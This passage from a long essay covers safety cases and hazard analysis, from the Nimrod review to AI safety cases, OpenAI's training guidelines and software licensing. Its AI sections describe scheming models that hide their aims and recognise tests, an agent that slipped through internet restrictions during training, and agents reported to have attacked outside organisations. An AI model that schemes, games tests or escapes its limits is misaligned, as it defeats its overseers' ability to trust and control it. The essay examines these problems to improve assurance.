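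Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The makers of the Therac-25 had reasoned similarly about their older software. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will treat its safety case as paperwork to finish. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* contrasts this attitude with Lord Cullen's view that a safety case should be "an aid to thinking about risk".

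In a later speech to the Nuclear Industry Association, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military regime had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He complained that the military routinely outsourced the documents to industry, and that they were long and written in obscure language. He also said that the people who operated the aircraft had too little say, and that auditors checked only whether the authors had followed the process.

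### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson thinks the safety case method itself invites the kind of mistake made in the Nimrod's safety case. In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. This is called confirmation bias, and it affects honest and competent people too. In hazard analysis, the analyst's job is instead to find out how the system could hurt someone.

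For example, an analyst who has to show that the nurse's check in the hospital's fault tree works could correctly report that the nurse finds 95% of urgent letters, without noticing the check's weakness. An analyst who has to show that it fails would look at the letters the agent has misread and find that the nurse misses 40% of them.

Defenders answer that a proper safety case includes a hazard analysis. It does, but the team that wrote the Nimrod safety case was also supposed to look for hazards, and did so believing there were few to find. Leveson also complained that there was little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. A country that adopts them usually changes its regulator, laws and training at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the safety cases contributed.

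### Trying to defeat the argument

The most obvious remedy is to have someone else look for flaws in the safety case. The reviewer needs time, access to the system and the power to delay approval, and shouldn't lose anything by using that power. Calling a reviewer independent doesn't achieve much by itself, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case shows.

Another remedy is for the people who write a safety argument to record their doubts about it. In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed doing this in a separate "confidence argument" that accompanies the safety argument. In it, the writers list what they don't know and explain why they think the gaps are tolerable. The chief executive can then disagree with them about a particular gap, which is hard to do when a document contains only reasons to approve.

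John Goodenough and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University went further and built the argument from attempts to defeat it. They distinguish doubts about the claim, the evidence, and the step from the evidence to the claim. Here is how someone might attack the hospital's first sub-claim.

| What the doubt attacks | The doubt | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A letter that never reaches the agent can't appear on the morning list | A daily count of letters sent and letters received |
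| The evidence | The clerk who checked the lists was on holiday for two of the six weeks | Someone else checks those two weeks |
| The step between them | The trial ran in May and June, but the longest queues come in January | Another trial with the clinics nearly full |

The team becomes more confident in the analysis as it removes doubts, and the remaining doubts stay visible. This seems better than collecting favourable evidence, but the team can only remove doubts that somebody has raised. An overlooked hazard may be missing from both the argument and the objections to it.

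Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename the safety case a "risk case", so that authors would start by thinking about danger. The proposed principles, as Risktec summarises them, include keeping the document short and having an organisation write its own. The British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority, which Britain set up after the review (UK MAA, 2014). That rejection is little evidence about whether attacking a safety case makes it better.

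### Safety cases for AI models

The idea reached AI companies through two papers from 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls would stop it from causing one. For a more capable model, the developer might argue that it can be trusted to behave well even where it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. The hospital relies mostly on the first two kinds. The agent can't alter clinical notes, and ordinary code stops it from moving an urgent patient past the deadline.

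*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It covers only the companies that make the most advanced models, not those that build products on them. A hospital that uses one of these models would therefore have to write its own safety case, with little knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

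These papers quickly became influential. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote outlines for particular kinds of risk. But Feakins and colleagues, who come from the assurance field, argue that the AI researchers adopted the name but omitted much of the method. The 2024 papers justify safety cases partly by their use in aviation and nuclear power, and that justification fails if the AI version omits what those industries do.

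Their main complaint is that the AI papers concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas in aviation, work on the safety case begins with the design and continues until the last aircraft is scrapped. The argument for an AI model is therefore usually that the developer tested it and found nothing too bad. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many.

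They also found problems with the arguments in the AI outlines. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The hospital example with 500 bookings has the same gap. They criticise a plan to write separate safety cases for different stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because a choice at one stage affects the risks at the next.

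Feakins and colleagues propose that developers start with hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and adjust what they build accordingly. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons could alter the training data before training starts. Managers could also discuss the dangers of a new design, such as a model that performs better but reasons in a form people can't read, before anyone builds it. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) also argue for assessing the whole system.

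This is mostly good advice, and starting earlier would at least make it easier for a developer to change its mind. But the comparison with engines overlooks that engineers know fairly well how a thicker turbine blade will affect an engine, while developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour until they test it. An AI safety case will therefore probably depend more on tests than an aviation one, however early the work begins.

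Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion to review a risk case alongside each safety case. They point out that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. Neither fact is a reason not to write both. Doing so takes more work, but it makes somebody responsible for finding out what is wrong.

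*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* also warns that asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage motivated reasoning. In the same discussion, Joshua Clymer says that safety cases will be valuable mostly because they help researchers think more clearly. Writing them drew his attention to problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. The two views are compatible, since writing a safety case can help its author think even if the result misleads the person who has to approve it.

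### OpenAI's guidelines

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

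The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside the company or its release to the public. This partly meets what Feakins and colleagues asked for, since the argument has to exist while the developer can still change the model, but the argument still starts after many decisions about data and design.

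The operational part is the most interesting here. Bu Shuqing's account for the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how it works:

1. The training team writes the case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
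5. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

The internal oversight body can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. Steps 2 and 3 directly address Leveson's criticism.

Whether they work depends on how the company treats unwelcome news. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that top executives ignored two employees who warned them about poor monitoring of models during testing, months before OpenAI's agents attacked outside organisations. A formal dissent is harder to ignore than an e-mail because somebody has to reply. But the reply can be dismissive, and a few senior people still make the final decision. A few days after the guidelines came out, David Robinson published an essay about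 leaving OpenAI. He thinks the company's problem is its culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines as a good list of aims that would put OpenAI far ahead of where it was. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. He doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about relying on lists of risks, which is reasonable given the hospital's missing hazard.

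Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development and use. These are probably early versions, since OpenAI had so recently called full safety cases an aspiration. An outsider would need to read one to judge how close it comes to aviation's standard.

OpenAI's leaders then proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a defined capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and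 don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's values because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

### What a passed test is worth

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, so the argument depends on inferring how the model will behave in use from how it behaves under test. That inference is weak if the model can recognise a test. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* considers the worst version of this problem, in which a model is "scheming", or hiding aims that its developers would reject.

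Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its model isn't scheming. An honest model always passes a certain test, and a scheming one passes with probability q. After the model passes, the probability that it is honest is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × q)

| Chance that a scheming model passes (q) | Probability of honesty after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the developer has learnt nothing from the test. The model may well be honest, but the developer can't show that it is, as a safety case requires. So even if a model is probably safe, the developer may not have a good chance of proving it. More tests help only if a scheming model that passed the others might fail one, and it won't if it can recognise them all as tests from the same clue.

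Researchers can estimate q by training a model to hide a bad habit and checking whether the test exposes it. This is useful, but a planted habit may be easier to find than one that developed unnoticed. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests, and a run can't go ahead if the rate exceeds set limits, according to The Indian Express. However, a model may recognise a test without showing it.

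*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how much an argument for trusting a model has to assume. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too difficult to check alone. The sketch rests on four claims:

- The agent has become good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest during use, because training continues.
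- The setting can tolerate some errors.

A developer can test the first claim fairly directly. The second and third, which connect the debates to honest behaviour in use, are much harder to test. The sketch identifies open research problems that would have to be solved before the argument could be compelling, so it is more useful as a research plan than as grounds for release.

The hospital can avoid most of this difficulty because some of its evidence doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A programmer can test the code that blocks late moves by sending it bad bookings, and that code behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. To check how the model reads letters, the hospital still needs the nurse's weekly sample of real bookings. The hospital should state in its safety case which claims rest on which kind of evidence.

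### Where the system ends

A safety case must also define the system it covers, and Austin Long thinks advanced AI makes that a problem. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, which usually contains the parts of the world the designer controls. Everything outside it is the environment. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer is responsible for things no designer can control.

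The hospital's boundary is fairly easy to draw. The agent, the database, the messages and the staff who check them are inside, while family doctors and patients are outside. The agent can only create, move and cancel appointments, so it can't change this boundary. But a more capable agent may change its boundary by writing its own tools, opening accounts or getting help from other programs. Mowshowitz recounts that in September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot that had been outside the system.

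Engineers usually assume that a system will be used as intended and within a stated range of conditions, and they analyse attacks separately. That division is awkward if the system may work against its designers, because the system being analysed is then also a possible attacker.

Harm is hard to define as well. A late cancer diagnosis is clearly harmful. But suppose a general assistant gradually persuades someone to leave a secure job, and a year later she is glad she did. People will disagree about whether she was harmed, and her own view may partly result from the persuasion. Listing this as a hazard in a safety case won't settle the disagreement.

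Long concludes that it isn't clear how to apply safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether it would work. He thinks the obstacles are questions in "agent foundations", the theory of what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals. He seems right that these questions matter for a model that can expand its own access, but they are less of an obstacle when an organisation can restrict that access. The hospital can refuse its agent an internet connection without a theory of agency, though it needs someone to check that the connection is really off.

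## What happens when development teams try it

A safety case needs a hazard analysis, and the developer's staff need time to do one. Researchers asked AI practitioners about hazard analysis methods in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The practitioners liked the methods, but many doubted that their employers would allow time for them.

### Thirty practitioners at six companies

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies, four of them large multinationals, between June and August 2022 for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). All 30 worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as discrimination, but only two were engineers who built the systems. The rest were researchers, advisers and managers. None specialised in safety engineering, so the interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre as the example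 for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. The interviewer and participant then discussed each method for about ten minutes.

These people already did some informal hazard analysis. They read about the harm similar products had done, imagined best and worst cases, and worked through lists of questions. Four of the six companies had a formal ethics review, but some product teams skipped it where it was optional. Reviewers who found a problem sometimes had no authority to get it fixed.

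| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What they liked | It gives an order to work in, and some already did something similar | It starts from the people affected and what they could lose, and covers how a model interacts with people and other systems |
| What stood in the way | It is easy to overlook how people use the product, and hard to divide a model into functions | It is unfamiliar, needs several teams to cooperate, and leaves open where the system ends |

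Some obstacles applied to both methods. Companies reward product teams for launching things, and one researcher imagined such a team replying that risk work "doesn't align with how I'm being measured". A product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Another researcher had found it very difficult to get people "to write down a model of the entire system", which the second step of STPA requires. Several people also asked how either method could work for a model with no defined application.

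One researcher said that for some risks, nobody could tell whether the likelihood was 10% or 90%. That makes FMEA's occurrence column hard to fill in, whereas STPA doesn't require a likelihood estimate.

The interviewees' account of the obstacles deserves more weight than their praise of the methods. They had met the obstacles at work, but many were hearing about STPA for the first time. Nobody carried out an analysis, so the study can't show whether the methods would have found anything.

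### Fear of what an analysis might find

An earlier, smaller study covered liability in more detail. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) spoke to eight people, including the safety lead of a self-driving car company and the co-founder of a start-up. They had approached 37 people through personal contacts and referrals and expected more to agree. Two of the eight asked to see the questions first to make sure they could get approval to answer them.

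Some organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later blame them for having known. This is bad for safety but understandable, because a worksheet listing a danger can hurt the company in court if it released the product anyway. According to Martelaro and colleagues, formal analysis happened mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, where companies had to do it.

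One participant invented a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company. The company appreciated the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Another participant said you had to start the work again as soon as you finished it. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, which somebody had to update by hand whenever the product changed.

Company culture could help or hurt hazard analysis. One participant's former employer paid a bonus to anyone who had reported a possible failure that later happened. The bonus seems not to have covered warnings that led to a repair and so prevented the failure. A designer on another team was usually left out of hazard discussions because he didn't have "AI" in his job title, although a designer may well know more than the engineers about how people misuse a screen. A consultant complained that some companies did hazard analysis mainly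 to placate newer staff.

Both sets of interviews are more than four years old. The companies have since moved on to agents, and new laws may have changed their incentives, so the findings are more useful for knowing which obstacles to look for than for estimating how common they are today.

### Researchers try the methods themselves

The lead researcher from the 30 interviews later worked with colleagues to apply both methods to image generators that artists use in their work (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond the ML Model*). They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such generators. The researchers then did one FMEA and one STPA for each of three stages: preparing the training data, connecting the model to other software, and an artist's use of the finished tool.

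They found possible technical, social and ethical problems at these stages without detailed knowledge of the model, which is encouraging for anyone who buys a model from another company. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, or 60 to 72 hours on all six, not counting the workshops and interviews.

Rismani and colleagues describe the analyses as illustrative rather than full. The analyses show that researchers who know the methods can produce a list of plausible hazards in a few days. A product team about to launch has a deadline to meet and must also act on the hazards it finds.

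### An audit before release

Companies could make time for this work by building it into a review that every product has to pass. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed an internal audit of this kind in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020).

A dedicated team of employees examines the product during development and compares it with the company's published AI principles. Unlike most outside auditors, the team can see the training data and unfinished versions of the model. Before the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), someone collects known problems from published research, technical documents and interviews with designers, engineers and managers. The FMEA then identifies how the product could fail. The documents from each stage of the audit make up the audit report. Managers can use the findings to change the product or abandon it.

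Raji and colleagues wanted the audit to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" because AI companies usually worked fast. They also recognised that internal auditors see more than outsiders but are less independent of the company, so they designed the audit to produce records that an outside auditor could check later.

This was a proposal, and in 2020 they knew of nobody who had used FMEA to look for ethical risks in a large-scale AI product. By 2022, internal review was fairly common at the companies in the interview study, but practitioners there mostly described brainstorming, tests and lists of questions, and only a few saw a resemblance to FMEA. Those companies seem to have established review before release without the systematic failure analysis.

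### What frontier developers disclose

The companies with the most advanced models have received similar advice. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They concluded that the techniques would certainly not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies should not skip the "straightforward step" of learning from other industries.

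In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) looked for such techniques in the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Where the companies explained how they identified hazards, they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method. Experts in a workshop can find important hazards, but only those that occur to somebody in the room. Guide words and tables of commands are designed to make people consider hazards they would otherwise miss.

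A newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI says it uses "structured processes" to identify risks and develop scenarios, drawing on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts, industry bodies and governments. But the document doesn't explain how these processes are structured or name FMEA, HAZOP, STPA or any comparable method, so OpenAI's public account of how it identifies risks has changed little since Mylius looked at it.

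The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For most of these, OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what the models can do. One tier is for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The tiers help the company decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but they don't identify which safeguard would fail first or who would notice.

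OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is good practice. On Ariane 5, a written condition about the rocket's speed might have led someone to recheck the unprotected number.

If a company publishes four categories without explaining how it chose them, outsiders can't tell whether a fifth is missing. The company may use a method internally that it left out of the public document, and the dissent reports in OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines may also bring missing hazards to light. The hospital still can't rely on such a framework for its own hazards, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes an incident that kills more than 50 people, whereas the hospital's late diagnoses would happen one at a time.

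### Asking a model to do the analysis

If hazard analysis takes too long, a language model could write the first draft. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on using language models in safety engineering. The largest group, 29 papers, concerned FMEA, while STPA and fault trees had ten each. In 26 papers, researchers discussed the idea without building a full system, and in another 38 they relied mainly on careful prompts.

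The models quickly produced useful suggestions, but they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, wrote generic entries and proposed weak remedies. Gangopadhyay and colleagues add that many researchers tested the models on small or public examples, which may have been in the training data. A model that lists the hazards of a well-known textbook system may therefore be reproducing an existing analysis.

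Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, collects scores from several earlier comparisons:

- Diemert and Weber (2023) found useful information in 64% of a model's hazard analysis responses.
- Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed correction by an expert.
- Qi and colleagues (2025) had four models carry out HAZOP studies, and between 19% and 37% of the scenarios were valid.

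Newer models would probably score higher. But these scores measure how much of the output was good, not how many of the real hazards the models found. An expert can delete a bad row from a worksheet in seconds but will find it much harder to notice a missing one, especially if reading the draft affects which hazards they think of.

### How a draft can narrow the search

Siddique argues that an analyst who starts from an AI's list of hazards tends to think in its categories, and spends most of her time checking the list instead of looking for what it left out. If she thinks of a hazard that isn't on the list, she may doubt herself. Her manager, who saw the list appear in minutes, may give her less time.

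To show how these effects could combine, Siddique supposes that the analyst alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI alone 65%. The AI's categories leave the analyst 80% of the possibilities she would otherwise consider. She keeps 30% of her effort for independent search, holds on to 70% of the hazards the AI didn't list, and gets 60% of the usual time. The factors multiply:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

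So the analyst finds only about a tenth as many of the AI's missed hazards as she would have found on her own, or 8.6% of them instead of 85%. Together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

The pair finds 68% of the hazards, which is worse than the analyst's 85% alone. Now suppose that she writes her own list first and then asks the AI what is missing. Seeing her list reduces the AI's ability to find new hazards to 70% of what it was, and she accepts 70% of its valid suggestions:

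0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90

These results are theoretical, because Siddique chose the values for illustration and nobody has measured them in safety work. The paper also wrongly puts the AI's break-even point in the first arrangement at 74% of hazards, when its own formula gives about 84%. A third arrangement, in which people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, scores 88%, but only because it uses three analysts. With one analyst, the formula gives 84%, slightly less than that analyst would find alone.

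Siddique does cite a measured result from another kind of work, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That study dates from 2023 and AI models have improved since, so the effect may not be the same size in hazard analysis today. But asking analysts to write their own list first takes little effort, and it seems sensible even if the effect is much smaller.

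### A tool that analyses itself

In a July 2026 proposal, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues present a tool they built for STPA that tries to control the model with ordinary code. The model first suggests losses, hazards and a control structure. The code then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, and the model must fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Other code looks for vague requirements and unverified safety standards. If it finds errors, the tool won't produce a report for distribution unless an engineer gives a written reason.

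This is a good use of code, but the code can't create a blank for a controller that isn't in the structure. If the model left out family doctors, as the hospital's table of controllers did, the tool would produce a tidy analysis that left them out too.

Tetteh and colleagues also used STPA on the tool and derived eight rules for running it, such as logging every call to the model, in addition to 21 rules about the content of an analysis. They tested the content rules with 20 requests designed to provoke bad work, including invented citations and missing types of unsafe command. The share of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80% with the content rules, though the team wrote the scoring rules themselves.

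Their other results are harder to interpret. Five models analysed the same three machines, and the average number of unsafe commands they listed per machine ranged from 45 to 183. The longer lists may contain more real dangers or just more text. Two strong models recovered all eight running rules when they analysed the tool, but those rules were already in their instructions. Two weaker models mentioned three of the eight when given the full instructions and six when given no rules.

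In an earlier trial, stronger instructions seemed to make the models cover more of the rules, but Tetteh and colleagues could not reproduce this. They measured coverage by searching the analyses for particular wording, and no safety engineer has yet scored them independently. So the tool can check that an analysis is complete in form, but we don't know whether it finds the hazards that matter.

### Costs, benefits and the missing failures

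There are few figures on what hazard analysis costs, and fewer on what it achieves.

| Analysis | Reported cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues, image generators | 10 to 12 hours for each analysis, after gathering the information | Possible failures and hazards, with no count of harm prevented |
| Google, one approved design | 26 engineer hours | Seven critical flaws |
| Tetteh and colleagues, automated STPA | Tens of dollars in model fees for all the experiments | 45 to 183 unsafe commands per machine, depending on the model |

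Only Google's figures relate the hours spent to flaws that someone judged serious, and they come from advocates of the method. Siddique mentions sellers of AI tools who promise to cut certification work by 60% to 80%. That saving is useful only if the analysis still finds the important hazards.

Twelve hours is not much for a company about to release a product to the public. The practitioners' complaints about time make more sense if they have to repeat the work. A team that releases a new version every week and redoes the whole analysis each time would spend over 600 hours a year on it. It could save most of that time by updating only the rows a change affects, but the spreadsheets that Martelaro's participants described make those rows hard to trace.

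Published accounts are also biased toward successes. Suppose 20 teams try hazard analysis and five find it useful. Four of those five publish an account, because it makes them look careful, but only one of the 15 disappointed teams does. A reader would see an 80% success rate when the true rate was 25%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but companies that fear liability have good reason not to describe an analysis they abandoned halfway, or one that found a hazard they didn't fix.

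The people interviewed also cannot represent teams that never considered hazard analysis. Martelaro and colleagues heard from eight of the 37 people they approached, and the 30 people in the larger study already worked on AI risks.

In a fairer test, researchers would recruit similar product teams before any had started, randomly choose which ones used the method, and publish every result. They would record the hours spent, the design changes made and the serious faults that appeared in the following year. They would probably have to promise the companies anonymity to get them to take part.

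## Professional licences, teaching and research review

Some reviewers in the interview study found problems in a product but had no authority to get them fixed. Other proposals would give someone outside the product team the power to refuse something before a product exists.

| Proposal | Who can refuse | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A licensed engineer | Her signature on a design |
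| Licensing | A state licensing board | The right to practise |
| Code of ethics | A professional society | Membership |
| Teaching | A university | A pass mark |
| Peer review | A conference or journal | Publication |
| Conditional funding | A review panel | The release of a grant |

### The engineer who signs

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge is personally liable for them. The state can fine her or take away her licence if she practises beyond her competence. Many other people may have worked on the bridge, but only the person who authorises the design needs a licence.

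The computer scientist David Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, wants similar rules for people who create certain kinds of software. A licensing authority would admit qualified developers and discipline bad ones, and an accreditation authority would check that degree courses teach what a licence requires. He also wants "demand-side legislation", laws that allow only licensed professionals to supply certain products. He thinks licensing would hardly matter without such laws, because an employer could hire someone without a licence.

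With such a law, an engineer who had no time for a hazard analysis could refuse to sign until she had time to do one. Her manager couldn't give the job to an unlicensed colleague, and a licensed one would risk his own career by signing. Parnas expects some employers to dislike this, since licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before their employer's profit.

Parnas cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of bad software design. Its software did what Boeing had specified, so testing its developers' programming skills would not have prevented the crashes. A licence would have helped only if it made someone answerable for Boeing's hazard rating. He does want licensed developers to be able to do much more than write good programs.

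### The Texas licence and the national examination

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. According to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, supporters expected licensing to improve programmers' education and software development. A 1999 bill in the Texas Legislature would have stopped new licences until the state acted on an advisory committee's recommendations, but the bill died in committee.

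Few people applied, and in May 2002 Texas had 44 licensed software engineers. At first, applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, could skip the examinations if enough licensed engineers vouched for them. The state closed that route in 2006, and for the next seven years candidates had to take an examination in another branch of engineering.

NCEES, the national council that runs the engineering examinations, first held one in software engineering in 2013. It reports that the examination attracted 81 candidates in its first five sittings. The council reviews any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it held this one for the last time in April 2019. In April 2017, the software examination had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical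 engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

The numbers were low for two main reasons. The council's director of examinations told NSPE, the professional engineers' society, that it is hard to attract candidates if state boards aren't regulating the profession. Candidates also had to pass a general engineering examination first, and IEEE-USA InSight points out that many competent software engineers have backgrounds that don't prepare them for it. InSight directs those who are prepared to the computer engineering examination, which includes some software design.

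So most software engineers didn't want a licence that no law required. That is weak evidence about Parnas's proposal, which depends on a law requiring one. The figures also count candidates, so they don't measure whether licensed engineers produced safer software.

### The case against

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, opposed the Texas licence. Its council called licensing premature in May 1999, and a year later withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing.

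ACM also set up a task force on safety-critical software under John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had tested in the 1980s whether separately written programs fail independently. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* gives the task force's reasons for unanimously rejecting licensing. The most important is that nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company. In 2001 only about 40% of civil engineers and 10% of electrical engineers had a licence. Almost everybody who writes safety-critical software would also be exempt, since few people write it alone and sell it directly to the public.

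This is a strong objection to extending the existing system, but Parnas wants to change the law that creates the exemption. The two sides disagree more about whether legislators should pass a different law than about what a licence would do under the existing one.

The task force's objections to the examination apply under either law. The general paper covers chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying these would take time that students need for computing. The council had also switched to multiple-choice questions after candidates challenged their marks in subjectively graded ones. Multiple choice is a poor way to test hazard analysis, because so much of the analysis depends on judgement.

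Licensing would also expose software engineers to malpractice suits, which American courts had rejected partly because software engineering wasn't a licensed profession. Malpractice insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year, and the task force feared that juries and insurers would gradually decide what counted as good practice. An insurer might offer a discount to engineers who do a hazard analysis, but an engineer who was personally liable might avoid looking for hazards, as some companies already do.

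### Whether there is anything to examine

An examination needs agreed content, but the task force found no generally accepted body of knowledge for safety-critical software. An IEEE committee was trying to write down what software engineers should know, but had explicitly left out the knowledge that safety-critical systems require. The techniques had also received little scientific evaluation, which made it hard to agree on what to include.

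Parnas agrees that attempts to define a body of knowledge will fail, because there is too much to know, people disagree about what is important, and much of it concerns tools that soon go out of date. But he concludes that the authorities should examine capabilities instead, meaning what a developer can do with a small set of lasting principles.

Jackson would probably object to both plans, because he doesn't think software engineering is one discipline. Civil engineers don't design cars, and nobody groups them with car designers in a single profession of "tangible engineering". On his view, it would make more sense to test people who build radiotherapy machines on their knowledge of those machines.

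Testing capabilities is better than testing facts. Medical schools do this by having students examine actors who play patients. An engineering board could give candidates a description of a system, such as the hospital's appointment agent, and see whether they notice that nobody checks urgent patients after their appointments are moved. Marking would remain a problem, because experts would have to agree on the marks and disappointed candidates might still sue.

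An examination in hazard analysis alone would also be narrower than one in software engineering, and it would go out of date more slowly, because engineers still use failure worksheets and fault trees, which are more than half a century old. But there is only modest evidence that any of these methods prevents accidents, so passing would show that a candidate could apply a method, not that her systems are safe.

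### What the ACM code asks for

A code of ethics is easier to introduce than a licence. Under the current ACM code, adopted in June 2018, members should thoroughly evaluate computer systems and their impacts, including possible risks, and take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems (ACM, 2018). If a system's future risks are not reliably predictable, the system needs frequent risk reassessment as its use evolves, "or it should not be deployed". Taken literally, this would rule out releasing a general-purpose model without continuing to analyse its risks.

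Under the clauses that cover later stages, members should report signs of risk, and may need to do so outside their organisation if its leaders don't act. They should also take care when they change or retire a system that people depend on. This would apply to a developer that withdraws the model behind the hospital's agent.

The ACM code is demanding but weakly enforced. ACM treats violations as inconsistent with membership and can take action against members who commit them. But a programmer doesn't need to be a member to get a job, and the code can't protect her if her employer fires her for refusing to release software.

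A code of ethics might still work by persuasion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer and made decisions in 11 short scenarios, most based on questions programmers had asked online. About half saw the ACM code, and the others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

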